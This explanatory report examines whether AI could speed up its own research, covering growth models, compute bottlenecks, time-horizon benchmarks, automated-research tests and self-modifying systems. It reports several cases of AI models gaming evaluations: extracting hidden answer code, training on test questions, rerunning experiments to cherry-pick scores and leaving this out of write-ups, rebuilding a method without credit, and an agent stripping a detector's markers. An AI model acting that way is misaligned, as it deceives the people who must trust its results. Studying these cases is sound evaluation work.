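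The table also leaves out the jump in labour when automation arrives. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. That would give OpenAI the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the number could be ten times higher or lower. Leading companies now employ thousands. So even if r were below 1, progress could surge and then fade.

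Taken literally, though, the equation implies that a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress 270 times as fast overnight, even at λ = 0.81. This is hard to believe, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell makes the related point that our ability to divide research among millions of AI workers and recombine the results may limit progress.

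### How large is r?

The values that Chan and colleagues use come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, and compared its growth with estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient. Their ranges, each of which should contain the true value with 90% probability, are wide:

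| Area of research | Range for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. These ranges also leave out any uncertainty about the equation and the choice of data. For example, a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique from computer vision that modern language models rely on.

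Ho and Whitfill also estimated r more directly, using figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimated that efficiency tripled each year, while spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. If computing power counts for two thirds of the inputs, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method also leaves out outside work that OpenAI builds on, such as academic research. Such research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth rate of inputs and raise r.

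The most serious problem is that software improved at the same time as computing power grew. Some software improvements help only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improves large models but helps small ones much less. Cunningham and colleagues cite *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and others, which estimated that software progress made training 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale.

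The appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives an extreme example. Let T be training compute and A be software quality, and let an AI's capability equal T multiplied by either A or T, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also grows. An estimate of r from the first increase in A would badly mislead anyone forecasting the effect of the second. If real progress works even partly like this, r is lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest.

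Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates ignore improvements after a model's main training, such as better tools for it to use. Counting researchers also misses the value of making each one smarter, and a thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. Nobody knows which of these errors is largest, so the evidence does not show whether the true value is above or below 1.

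### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips hardly grows. Ho and Whitfill made a simple correction for this, based on computing's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing was 59% of the total. A broader count raised this to about 75%, and they used two thirds. If labour contributes only the remaining third, doubling the AI researchers achieves much less than doubling researchers and chips together, and r falls by two thirds. Every central estimate is then below 1, and even the top of the range for language models is only 1.07.

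Ho and Whitfill's correction assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, σ (sigma), is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by choosing their experiments better. If it is below 1, adding researchers without adding chips eventually stops helping.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily towards computing power, the two inputs are good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow an explosion if r is high enough.

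They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. With σ below 1, software progress can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find. They consider that fairly implausible, since a fixed team of people could then cause an explosion without any AI.

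Both results rest on 27 data points. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They based this ratio on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training differently. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would not matter, but if it changed, the second result could be invalid.

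A bottleneck also need not prevent a large speedup. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a case in which σ is about 0.83. If a company added unlimited AI labour today, software progress would become about 30 times faster before the lack of chips stopped any further gain. The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With equal weight on labour and chips and λ = 1, the same formula gives:

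| σ | Greatest possible speedup from labour alone |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A sceptic who says that chips are a bottleneck could mean any of the first three rows. At a σ of 0.50 there would be no intelligence explosion, but at 0.83 there might be a large one, which would then slow down as new ideas became harder to find.

AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. But this would help only once, unless AI kept finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but if companies use the same gains to train more powerful models, the experiments have to grow as well.

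### Tasks that only people can do

The growth model assumes full automation. In practice, people may continue to do some tasks for years, and these could slow down everything else. Tadepalli's model separates progress in AI capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

Suppose AI did its share of the tasks instantly and at no cost, while people concentrated on the rest. The table shows how much more research this could produce than people could without AI. σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another.

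| Share of tasks that AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

Automating the last few tasks therefore matters a great deal. Progress can accelerate before a company has automated everything, but only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking fast enough. Efficiency also has to improve, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips would have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of improvement have returns above 1.

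Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate the returns to capability. The estimate assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people now did 40% of the work, they would do 16% after one doubling and about 6% after two. The assumption is convenient but doubtful, because deciding which project to start may take a researcher five minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

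Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli stresses that this share depends on the ranges chosen for those inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The results for efficiency are more informative. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

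The figure of 1.07 is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff. This calculation attributes all the progress to the growing number of researchers, although their experiments were growing too. Tadepalli deliberately left shortages of computing power for experiments and training out of the model, so the 49% would probably be lower if they were included.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, instead expect a series of one-time jumps in progress without a permanent speed-up. In their model, ideas hang at different heights, like apples on a tree. Progress jumps as each new generation of AI picks the apples it can reach. The AI then runs into diminishing returns, and people have to pick the higher ones.

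An acceleration can also stall when AI improves only some of the steps in training, because the other steps come to use most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

Chan and colleagues reply that automation might advance quickly enough to overcome these obstacles, and they cite theoretical work in which it does. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

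### Data

AI learns from examples, and the supply of new text on the internet is on track to become too small after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. These limits matter more if software progress consists mostly of better data, as Beren Millidge, a researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues, thinks it does.

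AI can generate its own training data in some subjects. It attempts a mathematics problem or a program many times, and the company trains it on the attempts that pass an automatic check. AI research suits this method fairly well, because a computer can measure whether a change makes training faster. Checking a result in biology may take longer, because someone may have to wait for cells to grow.

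AI could therefore become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues call this an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities, and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would count as self-sustaining in software, but might have little effect on the rest of the economy. But a narrow AI might eventually discover how to learn from far fewer examples, and its progress could then spread to other fields.

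### Training time

Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling of software quality takes less time than that. Their calculation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in rounds. Researchers find an improvement, build it into a new system and use that system in the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

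Ord proves that AI capabilities can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the length of each round of self-improvement, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a day, at most 365 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are. Even rounds that shrink towards zero can take too long, since rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to an infinite time. If each round takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite, as with the doubling times in hyperbolic growth. Infinitely many rounds then fit into a finite time, so even a fixed gain in each round is enough to reach infinity.

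But a minimum generation time does not prevent an intelligence explosion. Suppose every round takes three months, and the gains are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold. Software quality then rises by a factor of 1,024 in one year, faster than in Chan and colleagues' example, though it remains finite at every date. If every round instead brings a fourfold gain, quality doubles every six weeks. That is three times the starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, but progress does not speed up any further.

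Ord thinks a version of this last case is plausible. Growth would first accelerate as AI shortened each round, then continue at a fast exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. That limit could come from chips, training data or the general design of the AI, and it could be far below the greatest possible intelligence.

Companies might shorten the rounds by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of retraining it from scratch, or by using more efficient software to speed up training. Nobody knows how much time either would save. A simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* suggests that in the first year after full automation, AI progress could easily average more than three times its recent pace and might exceed ten times, but would not reach thirty times without a major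 new approach to AI. These conclusions also held when the simulated AI used some of its gains to shorten training.

Forethought attributes about half of recent AI progress to software and the other half to more computing power. By that accounting, Chan and colleagues' tenfold speedup in software would make AI as a whole progress only about five times faster if the number of chips stopped growing. A year's progress at the current rate would then take about ten weeks.

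### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback must be for self-sustaining acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and that finding the next doubling takes twice as much research effort. For acceleration to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

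They then compared this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported amounts to 9% per point. Meeting the threshold of 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold uplift over the same period. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and uplift overstates the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs chips.

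But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so it could soon exceed the threshold even if the average for the whole period is below it.

The threshold could be wrong because it is based on the assumption that research effort has tripled each year, about as fast as algorithmic efficiency has grown. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than efficiency, the returns to research are lower than assumed, and each point has to contribute more than 15%.

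### Thorstad's and Lambert's objections

Thorstad objects that the growth assumptions are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. Believers have to show that rapid growth would continue while intelligence increased by many orders of magnitude, not just that it is possible or has already begun.

The history of research gives Thorstad good reason for doubt. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued over that period because companies kept putting more people and money into the research.

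However, the growth model already allows for such a decline through β, and research productivity can clearly fall while r stays above 1. This happened in the chip industry, Thorstad's own example. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings. That makes r about 5, though it would be lower for labour alone because spending on equipment also contributed. There was no explosion because people did the research, and their number did not grow automatically with each improvement.

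Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, especially for larger claims. Chan and colleagues' tenfold speedup requires software to become about 370 times better. Gains of that size have a precedent, since better algorithms reduced the training needed to match the early language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. But this happened while companies were rapidly adding chips and staff. There is no precedent for a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and a few years of data on r cannot substitute for one.

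The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research, but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth. Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models keep building better models, each generation brings a larger improvement than the last, and the process does not lose efficiency. Lambert expects friction to break the process, with more duplication and waste as companies add agents and computing power. Progress would then look "more linear than exponential".

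Small losses can be enough to keep progress from accelerating. With β at 1.01, progress accelerates only if doubling the number of AI researchers at least roughly doubles the speed of research. At λ = 0.81, doubling the number raises the speed by only 75%, so progress slows down. Companies would barely notice a loss of this size in any one project, but it accounts for the difference between the first and last columns of the growth table.

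But Lambert's conditions are stricter than they need to be. Every research organisation wastes effort, and progress can still accelerate if r remains above 1 after the losses. Nor do the improvements have to grow with each generation if the generations arrive faster. His prediction of linear progress also means different things on different scales. In the growth model, linear growth in software quality would require a λ of about 0.01, which means that doubling the AI workforce would have almost no effect. But a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index can correspond to exponential growth in software efficiency. Lambert says that AI coding assistants are transforming research jobs, which fits exponential growth in efficiency better than linear growth in quality.

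### What a serious forecast must state

Anyone who predicts whether AI will accelerate its own progress makes assumptions about all of the following. The last column lists ways companies could supply better evidence.

| What to state | Why it matters | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The measure of progress | A tenfold speedup in software may be only fivefold for AI as a whole. | Report the computing power needed to reach fixed test scores each year. |
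| λ and β, with ranges | The same r can mean a tenfold speedup after 17 months or after 32. | Publish yearly spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers. |
| How well labour replaces experiments | Unlimited labour might double the pace or make it 32 times faster. | Give similar teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. |
| The share of tasks AI can do, and how fast it grows | The last few tasks can hold back all the others. | List the tasks in real projects and record who completed each one. |
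| The shortest possible generation time | It decides whether growth can keep accelerating. | Report how long each round of training takes, as Ord recommends. |
| The supply of chips and data | An r from years of rapid growth may not apply to a fixed supply. | Test new algorithms at several sizes of training run. |
| The point at which growth stops | Every forecast of this kind fails eventually. | Look for areas where gains have started to shrink. |

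Randomized experiments with staff and chips would be expensive. As a cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

Forecasts that state these numbers can be tested before an explosion happens. Suppose AI took over all the research, the supply of chips stayed fixed, and software quality first doubled in 4.5 months. A forecaster who accepts Chan and colleagues' values should expect the next doubling within about three and a half months, while one who puts λ at 0.81 should expect it to take more than five months.

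## How much AI research can AI systems do on their own?

How fast AI could improve itself depends partly on how much AI research it can do without people. Researchers have tested this with tasks ranging from repairing a program, which a computer can grade in seconds, to answering an open research question, which an expert may need days to judge. The tests use AI agents, models that carry out many steps in a row with tools such as a web browser. By autumn 2026, agents were doing very well on tasks with a clear score but had mostly failed at open research.

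### The time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each of more than a hundred such tasks six times. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that rate is 50%. An agent that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any day-long tasks has a time horizon of about two hours.

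An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can work. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. They also can't do every task below their time horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tadepalli's model assumes that an agent can do everything below its horizon, so it makes automation look much more orderly than it is.

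METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revised set of tasks in January 2026 showed faster recent growth. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon doubled every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and every three months for 2025 models alone. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3 times a year, while doubling every three and a half months means growing more than tenfold. The same article predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

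For the newest models, the estimates depend heavily on how METR treats cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
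|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

With a doubling time of four months, the difference between 11.3 and 71 hours equals almost eleven months of progress. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, partly from other test scores, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

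The tests also contain few long tasks. When METR (2026) revised them in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that would take them at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the rest. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The statistical modelling matters less than the shortage of long tasks. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, a drop equal to little more than a month of progress at the recent pace.

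In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

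### Improving a score

PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can do post-training, the stage of building a model that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. According to Bhavsar's *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, an agent receives a base model, a test on which to improve the model's score, and one advanced chip for ten hours. The agent can search the web, collect data and run experiments, and it chooses its own method.

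The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, according to Clark in *ImportAI 449*. The developers' own post-trained versions of the base models scored 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had closed only about 6% in September 2025. The developers had far more computing power than the agents, which each had one chip for ten hours. But the developers were building general assistants, while each agent only had to raise one score. On a narrow test of using software tools, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's small Gemma model to 89%, beating the 67% scored by Google's own version.

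Some agents cheated here too, by training the model on the test questions or writing the questions into their own training data. Others stopped early. According to the PostTrainBench leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its ten hours were up.

In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done a similar job on one of the company's own products, post-training a smaller model, Luna, from what The Decoder calls "a fairly underspecified prompt". OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. The task is much more realistic than PostTrainBench, but this is a single success that the company chose to announce. METR (2026) warned that month that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise from. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no model in the family, including Sol,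 reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

More recent models have come close to strong reference programs on some tasks. Vals AI gives agents 24 hours and one chip to compress a body of text into as few bytes as possible, including the program that unpacks it. Claude Fable 5.2 compressed the text to 1.2505 bits per byte, 0.6% more than the reference program, at a cost of $443. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, needed 9% more than the reference program.

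Agents have also outdone people on a research problem. In April 2026 Anthropic tested them on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from the imperfect answers of a weaker one. This is a stand-in for the future problem of how people could supervise AI more capable than they are. The score is how much of the gap a method closes between the weak model's performance and that of the same strong model trained on correct answers. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97%.

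This success carried over only in part. On new sets of problems, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in coding. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents' method had worked very well on small models and familiar data, and they could try far more variations than two people could in a week. But a high score on a research problem can be of little use to a company that wants to build a better model. Many human discoveries in machine learning also fail at larger scale, so this problem is not specific to AI researchers.

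### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that comes closer to research because it requires an agent to think of a new method as well as improve a score. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, the equivalent of one chip running for four months, and no internet access. Epoch compared their gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique people had recently invented that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

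On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded illegitimate gains. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. This works even for a useless method, because when scores vary randomly from run to run, the best of ten will be about one and a half standard deviations above the average. The models' reasoning shows they knew this, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that used such agents would have to pay people to check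 every result.

Newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, so for them the test measured whether they could carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper, so thinking of the idea was only part of the difficulty.

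The test has two weaknesses that could make agents look worse than they are. First, SDPO is a published success, while most attempts to invent a better training method fail, so a good human team with 3,000 hours of chip time might have done little better than Sol. Second, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain why it failed if the limits affected the test.

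### Writing a whole paper

The AI Scientist, a system developed by Sakana AI and academic researchers, proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents it as the strongest demonstration so far of automating the whole research process, and *Nature* published the work in March 2026. One of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not know which papers AI had written, and the team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any that passed.

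The standard was modest, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If the team's three papers had each been as good as an average submission, about two would have passed, and the chance of at least one passing would have been 97%. The result shows that AI can produce a complete paper that reviewers consider acceptable workshop research, but it is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries other researchers would use.

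Peer review is unreliable even at major conferences. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. AI makes the problem worse, because a developer can submit dozens of papers that cost little to produce and announce only the acceptances.

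Kirgis and colleagues therefore designed the "shadow evaluation". They find a good research paper that is not yet public, give its central question to an agent, and have the people who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer. The graders have spent months on the same question, so they can spot mistakes that an ordinary reviewer would miss.

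They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given inputs unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate budget for experiments. The graders rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

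The engineering went better than expected. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had thought the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug. The graders also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

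The agents handled their first setbacks with those ideas poorly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults over about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

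It is hard to generalise from two papers. The collaborators had given the agents a median 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better, and an agent whose work deserved acceptance 30% of the time would still be rejected twice in a row 49% of the time. NeurIPS also rejects about three quarters of its submissions, most of which are written by people. The low scores and the graders' comments are therefore more informative than the two rejections. Kirgis and colleagues also ran two earlier pilots and repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they saw most of the same faults each time. In the repeat, the agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

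The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check their interpretation. They had no access to Anthropic's strongest model for such work, and some of the weaknesses may already be fading. For example, they cite a test in which leading models did not improve at a complicated board game even after 30 attempts with notes, but Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, including Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten games.

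### Systems that modify themselves

In all these tests an agent works on something other than itself, but a few systems rewrite their own code or the infrastructure they run on. The idea is old. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) explains that today's systems replace the proof with a test. They propose a change, run it, measure the result, keep the change if it helps, and start again.

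Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies this loop to programs. Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic check scores each version, and the models then suggest changes to the best versions. People choose the problem and write the check, and the language models stay the same during the search. AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing power on average. It also found a 23% faster way to do a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%.

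Since Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, this means AI is speeding up the training of its own successor. The feedback is weak, however. If each generation of models cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has it edit its own code, for example to give itself a better tool for viewing files. The edited version joins the archive if it still works, and its scores on programming tests affect how often the system picks it later. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14% to 31% on another test. Neither the language model behind the agents nor the procedure for picking them changed.

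Some evidence suggests that these gains compounded. Scores rose less in a comparison run where the first agent wrote all the modifications, so better agents could not help make the next ones. But a fixed language model limits how much an agent can gain from better tools. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in the month the paper appeared. With only simple tools, it scored about 73% on a larger set of SWE-bench tasks, a bigger improvement than 80 rounds of self-modification had produced.

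The startup Weco reported a similar experiment in July 2026. In its system, AIDE², one agent spent eight days rewriting the code of another agent that runs experiments, and the rewritten agent beat a version that engineers had refined for two years. Weco claims to have reached only the lowest of three levels of recursive self-improvement. Such an improvement shows compounding only if the rewritten agent is also better at rewriting agents and the next eight days bring at least as much progress as the first eight.

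Self-modifying systems can also learn to defeat their own tests. When developers scored the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents on whether they made up results, one agent removed the markers that the detector relied on. AIDE² produced speedups that were not real. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 concludes that hidden tests and private scoring prevent such cheating better than instructions do.

A self-improvement loop has little to guide it without a reliable score. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the records of their pilot runs and told it to improve the software that guided their research agents. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems.

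### What the scores can and cannot support

The table lists the highest level of claim each test is relevant to, and what further result would support a claim at that level.

| Test or system | Level of claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, PostTrainBench | AI helps researchers | The existing results already do, for tasks with clear goals. |
| Weak-to-strong research | AI leads most research work | Agents do as well on most of a laboratory's projects, and their methods work on its products. |
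| AI Scientist, Epoch's test, shadow evaluations | Full automation | Agents match experts on dozens of new questions, with every failure reported. |
| AlphaEvolve, Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² | Self-sustaining acceleration | Gains arrive faster from round to round with the same computing power. |

Scores on gradable tasks can make AI look closer to automating research than it is, because someone has already done part of the research by choosing the problem and deciding what counts as success. Companies can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so AI improves fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem. A computer could check their proof, but no program can determine after five hours that an agent has dropped a promising idea too soon.

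Test scores can also understate how much research AI can do. A test limited to ten hours on one chip is weak evidence of what a company could do with thousands of chips. An agent that fails to complete a project may still do nine tenths of the work, and a researcher can do the rest. AI's judgment is not always weak, either. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. By the time researchers publish a test's results, companies have usually released stronger models.

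Which error matters more depends on what AI companies need. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside these companies knows how much of frontier AI development involves open questions and how much involves improving well-defined scores. If a laboratory can make most of its progress by trying thousands of small changes and keeping those that work, agents that cannot write a good conference paper may still speed it up a great deal. If progress depends on a few new ideas a year, the same agents will mostly save engineering time. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 reports that AI now proposes and tests its own ideas in some company projects, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

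## Is AI already speeding up research inside the companies?

Tests on fixed tasks are weak evidence about everyday research, where people choose the problems, share the chips and wait for training runs to finish. AI companies have therefore begun to publish figures on how much of their code AI writes, how much faster employees think AI makes them, how much of the research AI leads, and how quickly the resulting models improve. Only the rate of model improvement is direct evidence of acceleration, and it is the hardest figure for outsiders to check.

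### Code and computing bills

Code is the easiest output to count. In September 2026 Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to an October report by Infobae on the company's securities filing. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic had put the multiple at 8 for the second quarter. Code per engineer therefore grew more than fivefold in about three months, but no estimate of the company's progress shows a comparable jump.

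The gap is not surprising, because code is only one part of research. If coding took 30% of a researcher's time before AI, even instant coding would make the researcher only about 1.4 times as fast. The gain is larger if extra code can replace other work, for example if a researcher tests ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use to combine two inputs, 45 times as much code would give an uplift of 45^0.3, or about 3.1, so the amount of code alone doesn't determine the size of the gain.

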